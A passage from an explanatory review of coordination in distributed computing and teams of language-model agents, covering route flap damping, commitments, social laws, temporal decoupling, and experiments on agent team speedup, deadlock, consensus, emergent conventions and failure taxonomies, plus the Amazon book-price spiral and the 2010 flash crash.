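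In simulations with larger groups of routers, one withdrawal followed by one new announcement could leave X without a route for up to an hour. With damping off, the route was available again within 30 seconds. Letting routers send updates every 5 seconds instead of every 30 made the delay longer, because the routers tried more paths. Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on real routers in a small test network. They proposed ignoring the series of path changes that typically follows a withdrawal, which removed the problem in every network they simulated.

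Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping works as intended only if a route flaps persistently. In their simulations, trying several paths explained only 30% of the delay after a single flap. Routers also affected one another's penalties by suppressing and restoring routes at different times, which changed how many updates other routers received.

The settings proved hard to withdraw. According to Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, the European operators' forum RIPE advised networks to turn damping off in 2006. RIPE recommended milder settings in 2013, after research in 2011 indicated that they were safe and useful. Yet Gray and colleagues found that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping in 2020, most with the old default settings, even though faster processors had long since removed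 much of the original reason for damping.

### Commitments

Agents can avoid some conflicts by committing to actions in advance. Nicholas Jennings argued in 1993 that coordination rests on commitments and on conventions, his term for rules for reconsidering those commitments. For example, a rule might let an agent drop a commitment once it has reached the goal, found the goal impossible or lost the reason for pursuing it, provided that it tells the agents that depend on the commitment. Without such a rule, agents carry out plans that no longer make sense. If they drop commitments without telling anyone, others wait for work that will never arrive.

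Decker and Lesser's system, generalised partial global planning, applies this idea to teams of agents that each see only part of a larger task. Each agent makes its own schedule. Five optional mechanisms let agents exchange views of the task, share results, avoid duplicate work, and commit to finishing work that another agent needs or would benefit from. In one example, agent Y can do a job that would help agent X. Y checks its schedule and commits to finishing by time 7. It tells X to expect the result by time 8, because messages take one unit of time to arrive.

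Suppose Y then finds a better schedule that would break this commitment. Y compares the gain with the value of the commitment, including any extra value that X has reported. If the new schedule is still better, Y looks for a substitute commitment, such as a later deadline or a lower-quality result, and tells X.

X may then have to change its own schedule and break a commitment to a third agent, so one change could spread through the team. Decker and Lesser observed that this generally did not happen. They gave three reasons: agents broke the least important commitments first, often had other ways to do a job, and had to get on with the work instead of rescheduling endlessly. They had not yet analysed this effect, however, and it might be weaker in teams with tighter deadlines or fewer alternatives.

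### Social laws and temporal decoupling

Agents still have to exchange messages even when their commitments are good. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes rules that all agents obey, such as keeping to the right of a path, so that many conflicts never arise. This approach lies between having one programmer dictate every movement and letting agents negotiate at every step.

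Their simplest law is for robots that move on a square grid and cannot sense one another. Every robot keeps moving along the same loop, which passes through every square. No robots collide, and each one eventually reaches its goal. On a 100-by-100 grid, however, a robot may have to travel 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. The law also depends on every robot moving, so if one breaks down, the next will hit it.

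A better law assumes that robots can sense others nearby. It creates a coarse network of one-way lanes, where the first robot to reach a junction goes first and robots moving along columns have priority in a tie. This lets robots plan nearly shortest routes if there are few robots for the size of the grid. The choice of priority rule matters because if each robot gives way to the one on its right, four robots that meet at a crossing all wait for one another. Finding a useful law automatically is hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly, but they identified easier restricted cases.

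Temporal decoupling splits a schedule into parts that agents can keep without consulting one another. Suppose robot A must deliver a glued part between 9:00 and 11:00, and robot B must start assembling it between 9:30 and 12:00. B must wait at least 10 minutes after the delivery so that it can position the part, but it must start within 60 minutes of the delivery, before the glue sets.

| Robot | Original window | Window after decoupling |
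|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 9:00 to 11:00 | 9:50 to 10:20 |
| B starts | 9:30 to 12:00 | 10:30 to 10:50 |

Each robot can now choose any time within its new window without needing to know the other's choice. The shortest gap is 10 minutes, from 10:20 to 10:30, and the longest is 60 minutes, from 9:50 to 10:50.

This makes the schedule less flexible. A delivery at 9:30 and a start at 10:00 would be fine, but the new windows rule it out. The two windows can add up to at most 50 minutes, the difference between the longest and shortest permitted gaps, so a longer window for A means a shorter one for B. Any feasible schedule can be decoupled, since a planner can give every action an exact time, but exact times leave no room for delay. If A cannot deliver until 10:25, the robots have to communicate again, even though B could still start at 10:40.

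### Checking before deployment

Isaacs and colleagues combine several tools because the accurate ones are too slow to test every configuration. Their queueing model takes seconds, their simulator minutes and their emulator hours. Stress tests on the real service take longer still and need engineers to run them.

The queueing model tracks how many requests are waiting and how many clients are about to retry. For the server with a queue limit of 150, it predicted a tipping point at about 40 waiting requests and 30 pending retries, beyond which both numbers were likely to grow and stay high. The server also got stuck in the simulator and in the emulator, which runs on real cloud infrastructure but sleeps instead of doing the requested work. However, the share of requests that were retries after the surge was 20% higher in the emulator than in the simulator, and the researchers were still looking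 for the cause.

These tools can find a dangerous configuration but cannot guarantee that a real service is safe. The queueing model simplifies timeouts and retries, and its numbers become less accurate as retries increase. At the time of the paper, the researchers had simulated at most three dependent services. They were using the method to advise teams at AWS, but they did not report whether it had prevented any outages.

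Anvil, a framework that Xudong Sun and colleagues published in 2024, instead uses proof to check controllers in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines. A controller repeatedly compares the cluster's state with a desired state and corrects any difference. With Anvil, developers prove that if the desired state stops changing, the cluster eventually reaches it and stays there. The rule in the two-server example would fail this stability requirement. Sun and colleagues verified three controllers, which manage the programs ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit.

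The guarantee does not cover how long the cluster takes to reach the desired state, or how it behaves while that state keeps changing. The proof also assumes that its model of Kubernetes is accurate and that faults eventually stop, much like the proof for the redesigned cluster manager. If the model leaves out a second controller that keeps changing the same settings, that controller could prevent a verified one from bringing the cluster to the desired state.

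### Coordinating only some of the time

Many cloud services consist of small clusters that coordinate internally and contact a central controller only when something unusual happens. According to Brooker, this works well for isolated failures, which happen so often that normal operation tests the response to them. But a power cut or software bug can affect many clusters at once, and the controller may suddenly receive thousands of times its usual traffic.

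Two other effects make such events worse. Recovery needs spare capacity, and an overloaded cluster may have too little even to add new machines. The reports that schedulers rely on also get older during a failure, so schedulers make worse choices, which can move work unnecessarily and add to the load.

Brooker describes three patterns that AWS engineers were beginning to adopt in 2019:

- **Constant work.** A system does the same amount of coordination whatever happens. Suppose 1,000 servers report their health every second, even if nothing has changed. The monitor then handles 1,000 reports a second on a quiet day and no more when all the servers fail. If servers reported only changes, traffic would be lowest on quiet days and would jump during the failure. The cost is that most of the reports are useless.
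- **Limited blast radius.** Clusters cannot communicate beyond a small group, so a failure has fewer ways to spread. But a cluster in trouble also cannot borrow capacity from outside its group.
- **Static stability.** Clusters keep working as well as they can when they cannot coordinate, for example by using their last known settings. This fails if the old settings have become harmful.

Brooker draws these patterns from engineering experience and gives no measurements of their effect. They are consistent with the 2025 AWS outage, when a rush of lease renewals far exceeded the management system's normal workload.

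### Central control and local rules

A single controller can account for orders it has given that don't yet appear in the reports it receives, and it can compare whole plans instead of one agent's choices. Decker and Lesser measured the benefit of comparing whole plans on 300 random sets of tasks. A central scheduler with a complete view achieved higher quality than agents using commitments in 57% of cases, the same quality in 36% and lower quality in 7%. On average, the agents achieved 85% of the scheduler's quality.

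The conditions suited the central scheduler. It received the complete view with no overhead, the tasks did not change while the agents worked, and the sets were small enough for it to start from an optimal schedule. The time needed to find an optimal schedule grows exponentially with the number of jobs. A central scheduler can also stop the whole system if it fails, although several copies can use consensus to choose a replacement.

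Local rules work best when there are many agents, conflicts are brief, and agents often join or leave. Robots that keep to the right can pass one another without a controller, and a new robot needs to know only the rule. Congestion control works similarly for computers that share a line. But local coordination does not always improve the result. In Decker and Lesser's test, agents using commitments achieved 14% higher quality on average than agents using none of the coordination mechanisms, but there was no difference in 71% of cases. Commitments more often reduced the time spent on jobs, doing so in 72% of cases, mostly because agents avoided duplicating work.

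A system can combine the two approaches by deciding slow-changing matters centrally and leaving quick reactions to the agents. In temporal decoupling, for instance, a central planner can set the windows once and let the robots choose their times. Agents can also share a little more information. Decker and Lesser's agents attached their current workload to each commitment, so the least busy agent could take a job that several could do. This tended to help teams finish sooner when their initial workloads were very uneven, but made little difference when the work was spread evenly.

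## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one feature of a team of AI agents, such as its size, and keep everything else the same. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, used such experiments to test whether results from distributed computing also hold for teams of language models. They name four properties that both kinds of system share: members have only a partial view of the whole (independence), exchange messages (communication), work at the same time (concurrency) and sometimes fail (fallibility).

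They also admit two mismatches between distributed systems and language-model agents. Ordinary nodes use fixed message formats, while agents write in natural language, which another agent may misread. Theories of distributed systems also tend to assume clearly defined failures, such as crashes, but an agent may return a fluent answer that is wrong.

Another difference is that copies of one model may make the same mistakes. If three agents each get 20% of questions wrong independently, at least two of them are wrong on only about 10% of questions, so a majority vote helps. If all three get the same questions wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

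Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that the mismatches between language-model agents and distributed systems make the comparison more useful, because they show where new theory is needed. If failed predictions also count as informative, the analogy as a whole is hard to refute, though its individual predictions are easier to test.

### Amdahl's law and the size of a team

Amdahl's law predicts how much faster a job gets when more workers share it. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among s workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the speedup is:

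S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 minutes and half of it can be divided among several workers. Five workers need 50 minutes for the half that can't be divided and 10 for the rest, so they finish 1.67 times as fast as one worker. No number of workers could more than double the speed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote a library of mathematical functions, a sales analysis or a program for drawing vector graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, some of which formed a chain where each subtask depended on the previous one. The researchers ran each combination five times.

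| Structure | Subtasks in the chain | Independent subtasks | Amdahl's law, five agents | Amdahl's law, unlimited agents | Best schedule, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.57 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, a program divided the subtasks among the agents in advance and gave the whole chain of dependent subtasks to one agent. As predicted, extra agents helped most with highly parallel projects and least with highly serial ones. Teams on highly parallel projects were typically about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. This was significantly below the speedup predicted by Amdahl's law, mainly because of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams. The Claude teams showed no significant shortfall.

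However, Amdahl's law can understate the possible speedup for these projects, because it assumes that only one agent can work during the sequential part. Here, the other agents could write independent functions while one agent worked through the chain. If every subtask takes equally long, two agents can finish a mixed project twice as fast as one, although the law predicts a speedup of only 1.33. The last column of the table gives the best possible speedup for subtasks of equal length. The teams therefore fell further short of what was possible than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

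Extra agents also use more tokens, the units of text that models process. On highly serial projects, preassigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens on average and achieved a speedup of 1.13. In one mixed project, 45% of the replies from a Gemini team contributed nothing, including several that congratulated a teammate on finishing a subtask.

### Teams that divide their own work

In the second experiment, the agents chose subtasks from a shared list and discussed their choices. These teams had a median speedup of 0.88, so they typically took about 14% longer than a single agent. The median for the preassigned teams was 1.36.

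In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask in the first round. Each saw that the subtask was free and acted before seeing the others' claims, much like the 100 agents that all chose the emptier server. One agent planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

Agents also tried to edit the same file at once, replaced functions that teammates had written, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 in preassigned teams. The system's file locks prevented simultaneous edits, but they did not stop an agent from replacing a teammate's work in a later round.

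Self-organising teams sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent communicated but completed no subtask. One Claude agent, Dev3, repeated for 13 rounds that it was waiting for subtask 5, even though its own message listed that subtask as Dev3's. Token use rose with the size of self-organising teams, but speed did not.

Teams that chose their own work seemed to cope better with slow members. In a typical round, the slowest agent took 1.42 seconds longer than average in self-organising teams and 2.64 seconds longer in preassigned ones. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this difference to faster agents picking up unfinished work. It may also arise because self-organising agents spent more rounds only sending messages, which may take all agents a similar time.

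The comparison favours preassigned teams in one way, because their plan came from a program that knew every dependency and took none of the agents' time. An AI leader would have to work out the plan and might get it wrong. The comparison favours self-organising teams in another way, because the researchers excluded runs that exceeded 80 rounds and repeated them up to twice. Only self-organising teams had such runs, so their averages leave out their longest runs. Self-organising teams using GPT-5.2 needed 60 retries for 225 planned runs.

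Agents also decided when a subtask was complete, and the system did not check that the tests passed, so some fast runs may have produced faulty code. All three developers have since released newer models, which might divide work better. The list of subtasks never changed, which is a more basic limit. Each run ended when the list was finished, so the experiments test how a team divides a fixed job, but not whether it can adjust the division as priorities change or new work arrives.

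### The dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a much simpler conflict, the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they each pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain, and everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down.

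In the test, each philosopher is an agent that can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down its forks or wait. An agent with two forks eats and then automatically puts them down. A run lasts up to 30 steps and counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken at the end of a step but no agent has two. This definition is looser than usual, because any agent could still end the deadlock by putting down its fork.

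The table shows how often each model deadlocked, in 20 or 30 runs per condition, when the agents could not send messages.

| Agents | Acting together | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

No model did better than random choice when the agents acted together. The difference between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 47% and 5% to 30%.

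Taking turns helped most models because each agent could see which forks earlier agents had taken. Claude's agents still deadlocked, mostly because they waited too often. Waiting made up about 36% of their actions in deadlocked runs, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents.

The deadlock rates for taking turns are hard to interpret, however. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say they also counted a run as a deadlock if it ended before every philosopher had eaten enough. Yet the five random agents together ate only about 1.4 meals per run and had a deadlock rate of 0%, so that rate cannot mean that everyone ate.

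### Why identical agents make the same choice

Suppose five philosophers run copies of a program that follows a fixed rule, and all start in the same situation. If one takes its left fork, they all do, so they are in the same situation again after the first step and after every later step. A philosopher needs two forks to eat. Since they always hold the same number of forks, and five forks are not enough for everyone to hold two, nobody ever eats.

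Language models choose their words partly at random, so they do not follow a fixed rule. But agents with the same model and nearly the same instructions still tend to favour the same action, and a moderate tendency can be enough to make them all choose it at once. Suppose each of five philosophers reaches for the left fork with probability 0.6 at every step, independently of the others. All five do so in about 8% of steps, and the chance that this happens at least once in 30 steps is 91%.

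The same calculation gives a chance of only 17% for ten philosophers. It is simplified, because some forks are usually already taken, but the result is close to what Hasan and BusiReddyGari found. When they increased the number of Gemini agents from five to ten, deadlocks fell from 90% to 10%. If the agents had always made identical choices, ten would have deadlocked as often as five.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tried other ways of preventing deadlock among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acting together.

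| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait occasionally | 0% | 0.28 |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

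With one round of messages, all the agents announce their plans at once and must act before they can reply. With three rounds, a chance difference between two plans can lead the other agents to adjust theirs. This takes four to five times as many model calls, and the agents carried out their stated plans only about 76% of the time. The instruction on which fork to take first, a version of resource ordering, needed no extra calls and produced the most meals.

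The instruction to predict what neighbours will do also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once. Because that advice is already part of a solution to deadlock, the instruction's effect doesn't show that reasoning about others is enough to prevent it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their results support the claim that a better protocol can help a model that usually fails to coordinate. But the model also appears to matter, because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% under the same protocol. They tested the instructions and repeated discussions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is uncertain how well these would work for other models.

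Twenty runs are also too few to establish that a method is safe. Finding no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Even at 1%, a system that handled 1,000 such conflicts a day would deadlock about ten times a day.

### Agreement that does not last

Discussion can help agents choose compatible actions, but it can also undo an agreement. A majority decision is final in Raft and Paxos, whereas AI agents may switch to a different choice after a majority has agreed.

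*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, their answers are 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong one.

The researchers measured how often agents change their answers by having a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, exchange solutions with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and AIME (competition mathematics).

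| Questions | Llama correct before and after | Llama's changed answers | DeepSeek-R1 correct before and after | DeepSeek-R1's changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88%, 96% | 17 of 100 | 98%, 98% | 1 of 100 |
| MMLU | 43%, 79% | 64 of 100 | 62%, 63% | 1 of 100 |
| AIME | 3%, 54% | 70 of 90 | 70%, 72% | 10 of 90 |

The weaker model often changed its answers, usually for the better, while the stronger model rarely changed its own. Ruan and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their proof that a team's answers never get worse depends on this assumption.

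But the results contradict it. DeepSeek-R1 initially solved 70% of the AIME problems, but Llama solved only 54% after reading its solutions, so Llama must have given a wrong answer after reading a correct one in at least 14 of the 90 cases. The proof applies only to agents that are better at recognising good solutions than Llama was.

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean that accepts an answer only if enough agents give it for several rounds in a row. This resembles a minimum dwell time, because a brief majority cannot end the discussion. With three agents answering GSM8K questions, accepting the first majority took 4.8 seconds per question and gave 85% accuracy. Requiring the majority to last two rounds raised accuracy to about 98%. Requiring four rounds did not raise accuracy further and took 9.7 seconds per question.

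Agents can reach lasting agreement on a wrong answer. A team of five models answered about 43% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems correctly, whether three, four or all five had to agree. Requiring all five took 26% longer than requiring three. Perhaps the other models had already adopted the same answer, right or wrong, by the time three agreed.

Aegean also avoids waiting for slow agents by stopping those still running once enough have agreed. When GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answered the same question, the slowest took 12 times as long as the fastest in an average round on GSM8K and 64 times as long on AIME, where the difference was six minutes. Removing one model would not solve this, because different models were slowest in different rounds. With commercial models, stopping early reduced the average time for a GSM8K question from 49 seconds to 8.

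The protocol assumes that a failed agent stops responding, so it can wait for the others. It has no equivalent defence against an agent that responds promptly with a persuasive error. These experiments also concern questions with a fixed answer. If the question is which server should take more work, the right answer may change during the discussion, and waiting for a stable majority adds delay.

### Agreeing and disagreeing on a network

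Agents in a large system may be able to communicate with only a few neighbours. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of 4, 8 and 16 such agents on five standard problems from distributed computing. In the consensus task, all agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. In the colouring task, each agent had to choose a group that none of its neighbours had chosen. In each round, all agents sent messages simultaneously, and after a fixed number of rounds they gave their final answers. A network passed only if every agent's answer was compatible with the rest.

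| Model | Consensus | Choosing one leader | Colouring | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 92% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% | 45% |

Identical agents tend to choose alike, which helps them reach consensus. If every copy of a model happened to prefer 1, a network would pass the consensus test without exchanging any messages. The high consensus scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents can resolve a real disagreement.

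Colouring is harder because neighbours must choose differently. Two neighbours in the same group may both move to the same free group and still conflict, like the agents that switched together in the road and server experiments by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari. The task always had one more group than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so at least one group would always be free and agents could avoid conflict by choosing in turn.

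Symmetry does not explain all the difficulty. Choosing a leader also requires one agent to act differently from the rest, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time. Each agent had a unique name, so a network could choose a leader with a simple rule, such as picking the agent whose name comes first alphabetically. Colouring, by contrast, requires many choices that must fit together.

Transcripts showed other causes of failure. Some agents agreed on a method too late to carry it out in the remaining rounds. Others followed a method without telling their neighbours. Agents generally believed what their neighbours told them, so a wrong claim about the network could spread. But they sometimes noticed a conflict between two neighbours and helped resolve it.

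Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents. Its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew, to nearly zero at 100 agents. Part of this fall comes from the strict scoring. If each agent independently gave a suitable answer 97% of the time, all 16 agents would do so in 61% of runs, but all 100 in only 5%. Strict scoring makes sense for a task such as choosing a leader, because a single extra leader can do serious harm. A few conflicts among 100 agents might be acceptable when they are dividing up routine work.

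The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models would probably score higher. The test also ends after the agents give their answers, so it does not measure whether they could maintain a valid colouring as agents join, leave or lose contact with their neighbours.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of agents can also settle on a convention without being asked to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the two letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. It could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

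Most experiments used groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet all agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while those running Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

After their first game, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. If agents always did this and had only two letters to choose from, matching pairs would keep their letter and mismatched pairs would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. Reaching agreement therefore depends on how the agents use their memory of earlier games.

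That memory also produced a bias that tests of individual agents did not detect. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, 50.8% chose M in their first game, which is consistent with no preference. By the third game, about 56% chose M. After playing M and then Q and failing both times, 85% of agents chose M next, but only 45% of those with the opposite history chose Q. Such differences made a group more likely to settle on M, although both letters earned the same reward.

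The researchers then added committed agents that always played the other letter. In the earlier file-format model, two equally good options would have a tipping point of 50%. In this experiment, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, depending on the language model and the group's starting letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Engineers therefore cannot use the payoffs alone to predict how stable such a convention will be.

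The two extremes are not directly comparable. The 2% figure is one agent in a group of 48 whose members remembered only three games, while the other models played in groups of 24 and remembered five. The committed agents in those smaller groups also had only 30 rounds to succeed, so fewer of them might have succeeded given more time.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced a known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that recognising the game would not tell an agent which letter the group would choose. When they asked the models about the instructions, every answer described a two-player game, not one played by a whole population. They also argued that memorisation would not explain why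 committed agents could overturn an agreement, or why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one unprompted.

These replies make it unlikely that the models were simply copying a known outcome. Training could still have shaped the habits behind these results, such as repeating a successful choice. For an engineer, the origin of those habits matters less than whether they are the same in other settings. A game with arbitrary letters is weak evidence of that, because real conventions, such as which tool a team of agents uses, often have different payoffs and switching costs.

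*Indirect tipping* (2026) extends this work to larger populations and confirms that the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies with the language model, the population size and the two conventions involved. In small populations, it can also vary considerably between runs. A mathematical model in the paper predicts the tipping point for large populations and includes routes through intermediate conventions. An intermediate convention that is easy to reach in a population of one size may become entrenched in a population of another, so a tipping point measured with 24 agents does not reliably predict the tipping point in a system of thousands.

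## Field reports from trading algorithms and AI agents

Some of the clearest field reports concern programs much simpler than language models. These programs set prices or trade shares by fixed rules, so an outsider can sometimes work out exactly what went wrong.

### A price spiral on Amazon

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the prices for more than a week and worked out the sellers' pricing rules.

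Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). The table applies these rules to the first price Eisen saw.

| Event | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
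| profnath changes its price | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook changes its price | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath changes its price | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook changes its price | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57 for the last of these prices, so the calculation is off by less than two dollars. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97.

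The spiral differs from the oscillations described earlier, in which agents try to correct an error and overshoot because of delay. Neither program had a target price to return to, so the product of the two factors determined whether prices rose or fell. If bordeebook had charged 1.001 times profnath's price, the product would have been just under 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero. Delay affected only the speed. Climbing from $134.97 to the same peak takes about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day and less than a minute at one round a second.

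Either seller could have stopped the spiral alone by capping its price. If bordeebook had never charged more than $200, profnath would have settled at $199.66. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, which would explain its higher price. This motive is a guess, but the pricing rules fit the recorded prices almost exactly.

### The flash crash of 2010

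On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes the crash as an unexpected feedback loop among trading algorithms, citing the official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the previous day. The paper attributes the increase to high-frequency algorithms, which can buy and resell within a fraction of a second.

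High trading volume is weak evidence about what caused the crash. Two programs that pass the same 100 shares back and forth 1,000 times generate a volume of 100,000 shares without changing how many shares either holds. Hammond and colleagues report that more recent studies, including one by Kirilenko and others in 2017, concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers, but did not cause it.

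These accounts disagree partly about what counts as a cause, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the terms used for metastable failures, a sudden imbalance could have been the trigger and the algorithms' responses the feedback loop. But nobody can rerun the day without the algorithms to find out how far prices would have fallen.

Trading stopped temporarily during the crash. A pause can interrupt a fast loop by giving people time to look at prices and stopping programs from reacting to one another. A pause would also help if the algorithms had only amplified a problem that started elsewhere, so a recovery afterward cannot settle the dispute about what caused the crash.

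The crash shows how little time people may have to step in. Eisen could watch the book's price for days, whereas the market's fall took minutes. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to push AI agents towards the same speeds. They add that traders who follow similar strategies and react to the same signals can destabilise a market, and that this could get much worse if a few AI models made the decisions for a vast number of agents.

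### Failure traces from teams of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents leave more informative records than trading algorithms do, because the agents write to one another in ordinary language. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such records, called traces, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen. The teams worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and failed on 41% to 86.7% of them, depending on the framework.

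Human experts read traces and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST. A language model then applied the list to a larger collection. The current version of the paper covers more than 1,600 traces and gives these shares:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
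| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores a teammate's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team does not check its result, or checks it badly |

The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.88 among the experts and 0.77 between the language model and the experts. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of labels. Together, the last two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so the label "absent" is usually correct. If the 94% covers a yes-or-no judgement on each of the 14 kinds, the model makes nearly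 one mistake per trace on average.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, gives more reason to treat the exact shares with caution. It used three additional language models to judge the causes of failures, and their judgments differed in the details even with identical inputs and definitions. These models had a harder task than MAST's annotators, since they were given only the team's final response and the correct answer. *MAESTRO* also found that different models fail in different ways, so the shares probably depend on which models the teams used as well as on which model did the labelling.

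### Whether coordination was to blame

Later papers use these results to argue that coordination matters more than the ability of the underlying model. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) cite 79% as the share of failures that come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". That figure matches the combined share of the first two categories in an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' paper. In the current version, the two categories add up to 76.5%.

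Neither figure supports the comparison with the base model. The three shares add up to 100%, so the classification has no category for failures caused by a weak model. An agent may ignore a teammate's message because the team has a poor protocol or because the model is bad at following long conversations, and both would count as misalignment. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe the failure rates as "in production", although the rates come from test tasks.

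The share of failures attributed to coordination depends on which categories one counts. Counting only misalignment between agents gives 32.3%. Loss of conversation history, at 2.8%, falls under system design in MAST, but *Token Coherence*, a 2026 paper on shared documents, counts it as misalignment, which would raise the share to 35.1%. Adding verification to misalignment, on the grounds that one agent should have caught another's mistake, gives 55.8%. Adding all of system design gives 100%, but that category includes failures a single agent can also have, such as repeating a step or disobeying its instructions.

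Even on the narrowest reading, coordination accounts for about a third of failures. This supports the claim that coordination is often a serious problem, but not that it is the hardest one. The most common failure is not necessarily the hardest to prevent. A clearer instruction might remove many design failures at once, while a rarer conflict between agents could persist after every attempt to fix it.

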